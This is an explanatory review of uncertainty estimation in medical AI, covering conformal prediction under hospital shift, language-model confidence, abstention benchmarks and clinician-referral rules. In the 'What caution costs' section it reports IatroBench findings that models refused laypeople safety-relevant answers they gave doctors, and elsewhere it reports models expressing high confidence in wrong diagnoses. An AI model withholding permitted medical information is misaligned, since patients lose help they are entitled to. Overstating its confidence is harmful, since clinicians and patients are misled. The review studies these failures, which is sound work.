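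Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026), in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, applied conformal prediction to cancer models that read tissue slides, gene activity or both. When the models had to name the biopsy site in lung cancer, coverage was 93%, but the average set contained 2.6 sites and only 1.4% of sets contained just one. Hu and colleagues call the sets a safety net because they included the true site in 87% of the cases where the model's top choice was wrong. That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because the top choice was right 45.6% of the time and the sets included the true site 93.1% of the time, so they had to include it in most of the cases the top choice got wrong. A worse model with the same coverage would have a higher percentage.

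Smaller prediction sets generally require a more accurate model. Huang and Razavian found that improving a network's calibration did not shrink its sets. Networks pretrained on tissue slides or chest X-rays produced much smaller sets for those images than general-purpose networks did, but pretraining on retinal photographs helped little with retinal photographs.

### How many calibration patients are enough?

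The 90% coverage is an average over patients and over repeated random draws of the calibration set. A hospital is more likely to calibrate once and apply the same threshold to thousands of patients, and coverage with that threshold may, by chance, be below 90%.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured how much coverage depends on which images are used for calibration. They trained a model to sort images of colon tissue into nine types and calibrated it many times on different samples. With 10 calibration images and a 90% target, average coverage was above 90%, consistent with the theory, but 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared with 200 calibration images.

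The 19% is almost exactly what one would expect. With 10 patients, r is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the threshold is the largest score in the sample. Coverage falls below 85% if all ten scores happen to come from the lowest 85% of the population's scores. The probability of that is 0.85¹⁰, or 20%. The equivalent calculation for larger samples gives:

| Calibration patients | Chance that coverage is below 85% when the target is 90% |
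|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

These figures assume independent patients. Two hundred images from 20 patients would provide less information than 200 images from 200 patients, because images from the same person resemble each other. The guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, but Kladny and colleagues worry that developers will take too much comfort from this often-repeated fact. A developer who claims 90% coverage should also report how many patients were in the calibration set.

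### Good coverage overall, poor coverage in a group

Coverage can also be far below the target for some patients if it is above the target for others. Mehrtens and colleagues imagine a skin-disease model used on a population that is 95% white and 5% Black. Suppose the sets contain the true diagnosis for 874 of 950 white patients (92%) and 31 of 50 Black patients (62%). Overall coverage across the 1,000 patients is 90.5%, which meets the target.

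The same thing happened with diagnoses in their experiment on real photographs of seven skin conditions. Coverage was above the target for ordinary moles, the most common condition, and below it for all the others, including melanoma.

You, Ou and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*. They used 106,488 first-day intensive care records from 82 American hospitals to predict deaths in hospital. For one model, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients but only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of the patients died, so coverage can be close to 90% even when the sets leave out the true outcome for nearly every patient who died.

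Neither the AUC nor overall coverage reveals this problem. When You and colleagues multiplied every patient's odds of death by four and recalibrated, coverage among the patients who died rose to 59.3%. When they divided the odds by four, it fell to 2.4%. The ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, was identical each time, and overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%. Temperature scaling would not have helped, because in a yes-or-no task it keeps all the scores in the same order, so every patient gets the same set after recalibration.

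Coverage can also be on target on average but too low for hard cases. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (Amiri Shahbazi, Baheri and Azadeh-Fard, 2026) predicted length of stay for 61,538 admissions to 3,793 American hospitals. Its standard conformal intervals had a coverage target of 95% and achieved 95.0% overall, but only 81.7% in the fifth of patients with the most uncertain predictions. The intervals were also 16 days wide on average, while the median stay was 3 days.

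To improve coverage for the hard cases, they divided each error by the model's uncertainty estimate before finding the threshold, then multiplied the threshold by each new patient's estimate. This makes intervals wider where the model is less sure. Coverage in the most uncertain fifth rose to 90.9%, and the intervals for the most certain fifth shrank from 16.7 to 13.2 days.

Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues also tested a purely Bayesian model, whose 95% intervals contained the true value only 14.1% of the time. The intervals were too narrow, averaging 0.75 days wide when the model's typical error was about 6 days. That width matches the model's raw uncertainty estimates, before a correction made those estimates 14 times as large. The low coverage is evidence against one badly scaled set of intervals, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that good uncertainty estimates cannot replace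 conformal calibration.

### Calibrating each group separately

The standard remedy is Mondrian calibration. The developer divides the calibration patients into groups, such as men and women, and calculates a separate threshold for each. The coverage guarantee then applies within every group. The developer must choose the groups without looking at the calibration outcomes.

The developer can also group patients by outcome, computing one threshold from the calibration patients who died and another from those who survived. A new patient's outcome is not yet known, so the algorithm compares the score for "death" with the first threshold and the score for "survival" with the second, and includes each outcome that passes in the prediction set.

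Group-wise calibration cannot give a model information that it lacks. When You and colleagues calibrated by both outcome and predicted risk, coverage among patients who died rose to 90.8%, but 63.7% of all patients got a prediction set containing both death and survival. This reflects the model's uncertainty better than the 16.1% did, but it doesn't help an intensive care doctor with most patients.

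The method also needs a lot of data. Five characteristics with two values each make 32 groups, so 200 calibration patients per group would mean 6,400 patients, and the rarest groups would be the hardest to fill. Mehrtens and colleagues note that it may be better to use that much labelled data to improve the model.

Pooling results from several hospitals can make improvements look larger than they are. If coverage is 80% in one hospital and 100% in another of the same size, the pooled figure is 90%, which matches a 90% target exactly. You et al. grouped patients by whether the hospital had recorded a given measurement, because patients who get a test often differ from those who don't. For a logistic regression model, using a separate threshold for each group brought coverage in the worse-covered group 1.9 percentage points closer to the target in the pooled data. When they averaged the gaps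 calculated within each hospital, the gain was less than half a point, mostly because errors in opposite directions no longer cancelled out. For another model, the small pooled gain became a small loss, although neither figure was clearly different from zero.

Clinicians would ideally want 90% coverage for each individual patient, but no method can guarantee this without further assumptions and still give useful sets. Barber and others proved this in 2021, in a paper cited by You and colleagues. Suppose a woman might have pneumonia, and no calibration patient has exactly her age, blood results and history. The calibration data would look the same whether everyone exactly like her had pneumonia or nobody did. To guarantee 90% coverage in both cases, the method must include "pneumonia" at least 90% of the time and "no pneumonia" at least 90% of the time. Since almost every patient is unique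 in this way, most patients would get both answers.

Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes avoids this, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. The reference class problem also applies here, because coverage, like risk, is a property of a group, and someone has to choose the group.

### What happens in a new hospital

The best evidence that conformal prediction can survive a move comes from intensive care. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality*, built their model on patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at one Boston hospital. They used separate thresholds for patients who died and patients who survived, then tested the model on other Boston patients and on a database from many American hospitals. With a target of 90%, the results were:

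| | Same hospital (4,187 patients) | Other hospitals (10,362 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.858 | 0.800 |
| Correct outcome alone | 60.2% | 49.6% |
| Wrong outcome alone | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Both outcomes | 29.4% | 38.6% |

The model ranked patients less well in the other hospitals. The share of uncertain results rose from 29% to 39%, while the error rate rose by little more than one percentage point. An uncertainty warning should behave this way under distribution shift. The model's ordinary probabilities also remained fairly accurate. Their Brier score worsened from 0.101 to 0.116, and predicted risks stayed close to observed ones.

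Yang and colleagues also report that without conformal prediction the model misclassified 43.8% of the outside patients, but this comparison is unfair. They set its cut-off to miss the same share of deaths as the conformal version, which made it wrongly predict death for half of the survivors. The conformal version's output also included both death and survival for 39% of patients, which could not be counted as wrong.

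The 90% guarantee does not apply to the sets that name a single outcome. In the outside hospitals, 19% of those sets were wrong. Of the patients whose set contained only "death", 852 died and 997 survived. Yang and colleagues suggest treating a set that contains only "death" as a red flag. That may be sensible in intensive care, but a doctor who took it to mean a 90% chance of death would be badly misled.

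You et al. tested more ordinary variation between hospitals by using separate groups of hospitals for training, calibration and testing. They compared patients who had a particular measurement on record with patients who did not. With one threshold for everyone, coverage in the worse-covered group was on average 3 to 4 percentage points away from the 90% target. When they repeated the test within one Boston hospital, calibrating on one care unit and testing on another, the gap was 6 to 8 points. A likely reason for the larger gap is that a calibration set from a single unit includes less of the variation found in the test data than one from several hospitals. The figures for the 82 hospitals are also pooled, so errors in different hospitals could partly cancel out.

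Coverage also fell below the target when Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour-detection model on tissue images from three clinics and tested it on two others. In a separate test, they kept the clinics the same and changed only how common tumours were, which also broke the guarantee. This happened because coverage differed between diagnoses. If coverage is 95% for healthy tissue and 70% for tumours, for example, overall coverage falls as tumours become more common.

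The worst failure on record here comes from Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*. Five models of chronic kidney disease, trained on data from a hospital in India, reached an AUC of 1.00 on other patients from the same dataset. Eniolade then applied them to 97 patients in Boston:

| | Indian test patients | Boston patients |
|---|---|---|
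| AUC | 1.00 | 0.48–0.58 |
| Expected calibration error, best version of each model | 0.00–0.02 | 0.68–0.76 |
| Conformal coverage (target 90%) | 80–98% | 21–25% |

Recalibrated probabilities and conformal sets both failed in Boston, and the sets gave little sign of it. For one model, 99% of the Boston patients got a set with a single answer, but only 25% of the sets contained the right one. The test was extreme because kidney disease was much rarer in Boston than in the Indian data (24% against 62%), and 7 of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India. The study shows that both warnings can fail at once, but it is little evidence of how often that would happen in a hospital that recorded all the inputs.

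Most tests of conformal prediction on large pretrained image networks have been easier, because the calibration and test data came from the same source. Hu and colleagues reported 90% to 93% coverage on what they call out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the networks' pretraining images. But they trained the final classifiers and calibrated the prediction sets on patients from the same cohorts as the test patients. Huang and Razavian's main experiments also stayed within each image collection. These results confirm that the method works when its assumption holds, but they don't show whether a threshold set at one hospital would give the same coverage at another.

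Conformal sets have been about as reliable as the probabilities they are built from. They worked in the sepsis study, where the model's probabilities remained reasonable, and failed in the kidney study, where the probabilities were useless. Using an ensemble as the underlying model may not change much. Mehrtens and colleagues used single networks throughout because earlier comparisons, including their own on tissue images under distribution shift, had found that single networks performed about as well as ensembles and dropout.

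### Weighting the calibration patients

If the new hospital's patients differ from the calibration patients in known ways, the developer can give more weight to the calibration patients who resemble them. This is weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each calibration patient gets a weight:

w(x) = (how common patients with inputs x are in the new hospital) / (how common they are in the calibration data)

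The threshold is then the smallest score at which the combined weight of calibration patients with that score or lower reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the new patient's weight.

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration patients are under 65, but only 40% of patients in the new hospital are. Each younger patient gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each older patient gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The 20 older patients then have more influence on the threshold than the 80 younger ones. The threshold is also less stable because, by a standard formula, these 100 weighted patients carry about as much information as 50 unweighted ones.

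Weighting needs inputs from the new hospital's patients but not their outcomes, so a hospital could do it before using the model. But it has requirements that are hard to meet. The relation between inputs and outcome must be the same in both places, which fails if, for example, the new hospital has a better treatment. The weights must also be right. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the 2019 work assumed they were known, whereas a hospital would have to estimate them.

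Finally, the calibration data must include some patients like those in the new hospital. This requirement may rule out weighting for many imaging models. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, a network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. If almost no X-rays from the first hospital resemble those from the second, the correct weights are close to zero for nearly all the calibration patients and very large for the few others. It may then be better to withhold the prediction, as the COMPOSER sepsis system does for unfamiliar patients.

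Under label shift, the weights can depend on the diagnosis instead. Mehrtens and colleagues suggest estimating local disease rates from the hospital's past records and reweighting the calibration set to match. This is much easier than comparing whole images or records.

### Recalibrating on local patients

Local recalibration is simpler and more dependable. The hospital collects labelled data from its own patients and uses them to recompute the threshold. This works even if the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, because the calibration patients and future patients come from the same hospital. When Mehrtens and colleagues recalibrated on 1,000 images from the two new clinics, coverage returned to the target. That test was probably easier than real use, because the images were small patches cut from a limited number of slides, so patches used for calibration could closely resemble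 those used for testing.

Calibrating a model for a new hospital requires outcomes from that hospital's patients, which the hospital would not have on the day it installed the model. In *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026) studied models that predict death from sepsis using gene activity in the blood. They held out each of four patient cohorts in turn, and calibrated on the held-out cohort only as a diagnostic check, which they called an "oracle" calibration.

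A hospital may be able to quickly collect a few hundred local cases for a diagnosis that a pathologist can confirm within a week. A model of five-year risk would need five years of follow-up, and by then the patients and treatments may have changed. Recalibration restores only average coverage, so a hospital that wants 90% coverage for each patient group needs enough local patients in every group. If the model discriminates poorly at that hospital, most of the new prediction sets will contain every possible answer.

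Hospitals also change over time, so a local threshold can go out of date. Adaptive conformal inference keeps adjusting the threshold, making the next sets larger after one misses the true outcome and slightly smaller after one includes it. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* tested this method on business data from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Most models had been near their 90% target beforehand, but coverage afterwards ranged from 12% to 100%. The adjustment restored average coverage but made the sets much less informative. In medicine, the method would also depend on outcomes arriving quickly, because it can't adjust for errors that haven't been discovered.

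## Can language models tell when their medical answers are wrong?

Softmax scores and conformal sets start from a fixed list of possible diagnoses, but a language model answers in free text and has no such list. If a doctor asks it why a woman is suddenly short of breath, it can write "pulmonary embolism", "PE" or "a blood clot in the lung", which all mean the same thing. It can also write a long answer in which the diagnosis is right and the drug dose is wrong. An uncertainty method for free text therefore has to identify which answers share a meaning, and sometimes which part of an answer is in doubt.

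### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a softmax probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice exam, it behaves much like an ordinary classifier because the answer is a single letter. A developer can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D and correct them with temperature scaling.

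A longer answer can be scored by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens, but the product shrinks as the answer grows. An answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a probability of only 8%. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes most of the effect of length, but the result still measures how predictable the wording is. If a model is equally likely to write "pulmonary embolism" and "a blood clot in the lung", neither can have a probability above 50%, even though the diagnosis isn't in doubt. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by showing a model its own answer, asking whether it was true, and measuring the probability the model assigned to "true".

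Some companies do not reveal token probabilities, so the simplest option is to ask their models how confident they are. The reply is generated text, and the confidence it states may not match how often the model is right. Stated confidence can help a doctor choose which answers to check only if it is noticeably lower for wrong answers, but The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI* describes benchmarking work in which even accurate models expressed almost the same confidence in wrong answers as in right ones.

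The training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot may partly explain why its answers are overconfident. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) summarizes earlier research indicating that models often retain uncertainty even though this training pushes them toward confident answers. If so, better prompts or directly examining the model's internal numbers might recover that uncertainty.

### Semantic entropy

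Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. For multiple-choice questions, the share of samples that pick the most common letter is a usable confidence score. For free text, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, which measures disagreement in meaning and ignores differences in wording:

1. Ask the model the question several times, say ten, with random sampling switched on so that the answers can differ.
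2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. A second language model usually makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the share of answers in each cluster. (A fuller version weights each answer by its token probabilities.)
4. Calculate the entropy of those shares, with the same formula as for a set of diagnoses.

Suppose a model answers ten times about each of two breathless patients, and no two answers use the same words:

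| | What the ten answers mean | Entropy of the wordings (bits) | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 10 pulmonary embolism | 3.32 | 0 |
| Second patient | 6 pulmonary embolism, 3 heart failure, 1 pneumonia | 3.32 | 1.30 |

Counting differently worded answers makes the model look equally uncertain about both patients. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which distinguishes the two cases. For one patient, it is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits.

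Clustering is harder in medicine than in trivia. "Haemorrhagic stroke" implies "stroke", but "stroke" does not imply "haemorrhagic stroke", so the strict rule counts them as a disagreement. A looser rule might merge haemorrhagic and ischaemic strokes, even though a clot-dissolving drug that can help a patient with an ischaemic stroke can kill one with a haemorrhagic stroke. Some questions, such as which painkiller to try first, also have several right answers, so high semantic entropy on them doesn't mean that any of the model's answers is wrong.

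The more serious limitation is that semantic entropy, like the spread of an ensemble, misses errors that the model makes consistently. A model that learned an outdated dose from its training text may repeat it in all ten of ten sampled answers, and the semantic entropy will then be zero.

### Probes and conformal filters

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal numbers to estimate whether the model's answer is right. The developer trains it on questions with known answers. A trained probe adds almost no computation, and researchers have trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. But usually only the company that built a commercial model has access to its internal numbers. A probe can also fail on questions unlike those it was trained on. A probe trained on exam questions may detect what makes an exam question hard, which could be useless when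 a patient describes her symptoms in her own words.

Researchers have also adapted conformal prediction to free text. Mohri and Hashimoto's 2024 version deletes doubtful claims until the rest of the answer is probably all true. The developer splits each answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score, for example by counting how many repeated answers support it. In a medical version, doctors would mark the claims in a set of calibration answers as true or false. For each calibration question, the developer records the highest score given to any false claim, then ranks these scores to set a threshold, as in ordinary split conformal prediction. In a new answer, the model keeps only the claims that score above the threshold.

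If the new questions resemble the calibration questions, at least 90% of the filtered answers will contain no false claims. But an empty answer counts as a success, so a weak model can meet the target by deleting nearly everything. The filter can also make an answer more dangerous even when every remaining claim is true, for example by keeping a drug's name and dose but deleting a true warning that the drug harms unborn babies.

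### Why exams encourage guessing

Most medical benchmarks for language models give one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is always at least as good. Training that uses the same reward reinforces guessing. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in a 2025 paper on why language models state falsehoods.

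A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" scores 0, a model with probability p of being right expects p − c(1 − p) points for answering. That is above zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c):

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
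| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The penalty therefore represents how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. This differs between tasks such as naming a rash and choosing a chemotherapy dose. The rule can reward a model for abstaining on the right questions only if the model can identify them.

### Confidence on difficult X-rays and scans

RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam), which the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released in July 2026, uses a penalty of this kind. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the benchmark tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. The models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earned 10 points, a wrong answer with high confidence lost 10, and "I don't know" scored zero, so the maximum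 total was 2,000.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Model A answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right, so it scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. Model B answers only 110 cases with full confidence, gets 95 right and 15 wrong, and writes "I don't know" for the rest. It scores 950 − 150 = 800, so it ranks above Model A despite making fewer correct diagnoses.

The radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, almost level with the radiologists, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on a separate index of how well a model hands uncertain cases to a human. Open-weight models and models built for medicine did much worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The CRASH Lab says several models would have scored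 much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

Accuracy on this sort of test has risen quickly. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that on the 50 difficult cases of the first RadLE, GPT-5 scored 30%, trainee radiologists 45%, Gemini 3.0 Pro 51% and qualified radiologists 83%. The second version uses different cases, so the figures from the two versions are not directly comparable. Still, if a model nearly matches radiologists on accuracy but falls well behind on the combined score, it must be assigning too much confidence to its wrong answers or too little to its right ones.

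The scoring is lenient by medical standards. With equal gains and losses, answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and many doctors would want better odds before acting on a diagnosis. If the gains and losses are also equal at the middle confidence levels, a model has no reason to use them, because the highest level gives the best expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. To make moderate confidence worthwhile, the penalty has to grow faster than the reward as confidence rises.

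### When the right answer is missing

A model in RadLE could abstain because it found a case hard. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead used questions on which every diagnosis or treatment offered was wrong. It took multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections and the clinical challenges in the journal *JAMA*, and replaced the right answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". It counted how often 17 models chose the replacement over the three wrong answers.

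On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Choosing at random would give 25%. GPT-4o chose "None of the above" 30% of the time, and several smaller models were below 25%. The wording should not have mattered, because each option was a way to avoid a wrong answer.

Guo and colleagues also offered "None of the above" and "I don't know" together. On average, the models chose "I don't know" for only 5% of the *JAMA* cases and a wrong answer for 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time in all three collections. Adding the option raised its rate of wrong answers on the *JAMA* cases by 3 percentage points but lowered it by 2 points on American licensing-exam questions. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, both effects reversed. Models consistently made little use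 of the option, so a developer cannot get a reliable warning just by adding it to the list of answers.

CLEAR calls the gap between accuracy and abstention the "humility deficit" and reports that it grows as models get larger. A larger deficit does not necessarily mean that a model abstains less, because the gap also grows when accuracy improves. A tiny model that picks at random scores 25% on both measures and has no deficit, while GPT-5.2 has a large one even though it abstained more often than GPT-4o.

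The test may also exaggerate the danger. The *JAMA* questions ask what the doctor should do next, and when the best action is removed, the second-best may still be reasonable. Guo and colleagues did not measure how close the wrong options were to the right one. They blame the problem on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to write answers that people rate highly. But every open model they tested had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment cannot show what that training changed.

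### Changing the prompt

BODHI, designed by an MIT-led team, is a set of instructions that makes an existing model consider its uncertainty before it answers. According to The Brighter Side of News, the model first classifies the task, estimates its own uncertainty, lists missing information and danger signs, and writes one or two clarifying questions. In a second pass, it uses these notes to write the reply. It answers if confidence is high and the case is simple, and recommends a human expert if confidence is low and the case is complex.

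The team tested BODHI on 200 difficult health conversations from HealthBench Hard, a benchmark from OpenAI, and compared two small models with and without it:

| | GPT-4.1 mini | With BODHI | GPT-4o mini | With BODHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that sought more context | 7.8% | 97.3% | 0% | 73.5% |
| Overall quality score | 2.5% | 19.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

Communication quality fell by about 12 percentage points for both models. The researchers regard this as an expected downside of hedged answers, and they suspect that the benchmark penalizes behaviour that makes clinical AI safer.

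The jump in quality for GPT-4.1 mini is encouraging, although its score was still low, and the project's page, *BODHI Framework*, calls the results preliminary. The rise in questions is less impressive, because the instructions tell the model to ask them. *Beyond overconfidence*, the team's 2026 design paper, says such a system should distinguish high-confidence predictions from uncertain ones that need more scrutiny. But when a model seeks more context in 97% of its replies, its questions give almost no indication of which answers are wrong. The framework also depends on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, and this kind of stated confidence has worked badly elsewhere.

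### Changing the training

*CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the training instead. It applies to language models that read a hospital note and estimate a risk, so it does not judge written answers. It freezes a model already trained on the task, then trains several small classifiers on the model's internal numbers and averages their estimates. The classifiers' training adds two penalties to the usual objective.

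One penalty discourages confident mistakes. If *a* is the probability that the model gave to the true outcome, and *u* is the entropy of its estimate on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty before weighting is:

−(1 − a) ln u − a ln(1 − u)

For an estimated 2% risk of death, one penalty is 0.19 if the patient lives and 1.92 if the patient dies. The other penalty moves each estimate toward the event rate among the patients with the most similar notes, and it has a stronger effect when those patients had mixed outcomes.

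Wang and colleagues compared CURA with an ensemble, dropout and the same classifiers without the extra penalties, on five tasks from one Boston hospital. With a language model called BioGPT, CURA had the best Brier score on all five and slightly better AUCs than the other methods on most. These are the Brier scores for three of the tasks, with a last column calculated from the event rates:

| Task | Patients with the event | Standard training | Ensemble | CURA | Same risk for everyone |
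|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Discharge within 12 hours of admission | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

CURA halved the error for deaths within a week, but predicting the average risk for every patient would have produced an even lower error. CURA ranks patients far better than that constant prediction would, with an AUC of 0.892 for these deaths, so the problem is its probabilities. The likely cause, as in the large comparison on retinal photographs, is the extra weight that every method gave the rare outcome in training. The main comparison did not include Platt scaling, a simple correction for such probabilities, so the results show that CURA improves on badly calibrated models but not whether it improves on that correction.

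Wang and colleagues also measured false reassurance, the share of patients with the event whose estimated risk was both low and certain. CURA had the lowest rate on four of the five tasks. However, both conditions depend on the same probability, since an entropy below their cut-off of 0.1 already implies a risk below about 1.3% or above 98.7%. A model could therefore do well on this measure by raising its risk estimates for everyone.

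### What caution costs

Suppose a model answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 800 right, and the 200 answers with its lowest confidence scores are right half the time. Withholding those 200 raises the accuracy of the answers shown from 80% to 87.5%, but it also removes 100 correct answers. A hospital doctor can ask a colleague about the withheld questions, but someone at home at night may have nobody else to ask.

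Prompts that encourage caution can lower accuracy. *Accurate but Not Humble* added a short instruction about humility to GPT-5 on BrowseComp, a non-medical test of finding obscure facts on the web. The model's escalation rate rose by 28 percentage points, and its accuracy fell by 6 points. A hospital might accept that trade-off, but it would need to know how many of the escalated questions the model would have answered correctly.

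Models also withhold medical information for reasons other than uncertainty. *IatroBench* (2026) tested models on the same problems in a doctor's words and in a layperson's. In one example, a model gave a doctor a schedule for tapering off a drug but refused to give a patient the same schedule. When a helpful answer conflicted with their safety rules, models gave laypeople the necessary actions 13.1 percentage points less often than doctors. Graders can easily miss the harm from these omissions; the benchmark's primary judge found none in 86.6% of the cases where a more structured assessment found some. Better uncertainty estimates would not help the patient who needed the tapering schedule, because the model could already produce it.

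## When should a model withhold its prediction and hand the case to a clinician?

Withholding a prediction prevents some errors but gives a clinician more work, so a sensible cut-off depends on how harmful the errors are and how burdensome the extra work is. The usual starting point is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied the problem for machines that read printed characters.

### The cost rule

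Let *e* be the chance that the model is wrong about a patient, C the cost of an error and R the cost of referring the case to a clinician. Answering costs e × C on average, and referring costs R. The model should therefore abstain when:

e > R / C

If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the model should refer any patient for whom its chance of error is above 10%. At a 15% chance of error, answering does 1.5 times as much harm on average as referring, so the model should refer. It should answer at 5%, where the average harm is half that of a referral. Kompa and colleagues describe the same trade-off as a training objective, with a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount between 0 and 1 for abstaining.

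Treating every error as equally bad is too crude for most diseases. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. A model that always answered "no cancer" would be wrong less than 1% of the time, so the 10% rule would never make it abstain. If a missed cancer is 1,000 times as bad as a referral, and a false alarm is 5 times as bad, the model should answer "no cancer" only when the risk of cancer is below 1 in 1,000. It should answer "cancer" only when the risk is above 80%, because the chance of a false alarm is then below 1 in 5. It should refer everyone in between.

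The rule requires the true chance of error, but a model supplies only an estimate. The earlier network gave pneumonia a probability of 98%, or 88% after temperature scaling. Suppose 88% was correct. Without scaling, the chance of error appears to be 2%, so the model answers, but the real chance is 12%, so it should have referred the patient. Over 1,000 such patients it would make 120 errors, which are as bad as 1,200 referrals, whereas referring everyone would have meant only 1,000. An underconfident model refers patients it could have handled.

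A threshold that worked on old data can also fail on new patients. Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from British screening services. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial run on 9,266 cases at 12 sites revealed a distribution shift, and the system needed a new threshold.

### Reading a risk–coverage curve

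Developers can choose a cut-off from observed errors instead of trusting the stated probabilities. They usually do this with a risk–coverage curve. "Coverage" has a second meaning here, the share of patients for whom the model gives an answer. Risk is the error rate among those patients. To draw the curve, the developer sorts test patients by the model's confidence, from highest to lowest, and calculates the error rate among the first 20%, the first 40% and so on.

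This is the curve for a hypothetical test on 1,000 patients. The last column is the number of patients the model refers plus ten times the number of errors.

| Share answered (coverage) | Errors so far | Error rate so far (risk) | Error rate in the last 200 added | Total cost, in referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1.0% | 1% | 820 |
| 40% | 8 | 2.0% | 3% | 680 |
| 60% | 22 | 3.7% | 7% | 620 |
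| 80% | 60 | 7.5% | 19% | 800 |
| 100% | 120 | 12.0% | 30% | 1,200 |

The cost rule's 10% cut-off applies to each patient separately, so the overall risk on the curve can mislead. At 80% coverage that risk is 7.5%, but the model was wrong about 19% of the last 200 patients added and should have referred them. The total cost is lowest at 60% coverage.

In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested a model that can dismiss a mammogram as clear but never diagnoses cancer by itself. During training, they kept recalculating the dismissal threshold and penalized the model for cancers that scored close to it. On 5,997 screening cases from Newfoundland, 149 of them with cancer, the model could dismiss 19.7% of cases while keeping at least 98% of the cancers for a radiologist, or 21.7% while keeping 95%. A model with the standard training objective met neither target.

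Loosening the target from 98% to 95% looks like a poor trade-off. It allows about 118 more dismissals, but also seven missed cancers instead of two. That is up to one cancer for every 24 extra cases dismissed, a higher rate than the 1 in 40 across the whole dataset. The benefit was also smaller at a new site. When Shafie and colleagues trained the model on an American and Australian collection and tested it in Newfoundland, it could dismiss only 13.0% of cases at the 98% target.

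### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every referral the same cost, as if clinicians were equally reliable for every patient. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018, drops that assumption. The developer trains the model on clinicians' past decisions as well as the true diagnoses, so that it learns where clinicians tend to go wrong. It hands over a case when:

model's chance of error > clinician's chance of error + cost of the clinician's time

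The cost of time is a fraction of the cost of an error. Suppose that fraction is 2%, and that clinicians are wrong about 8% of patients overall. Adding the two gives a fixed cut-off of 10%, the same as before, but the two methods can disagree about individual patients:

| | Model's chance of error | Clinician's chance of error | Fixed 10% cut-off | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 30% | 35% | Refer | Model decides |
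| Patient B | 8% | 1% | Model decides | Refer |
| Patient C | 15% | 5% | Refer | Refer |

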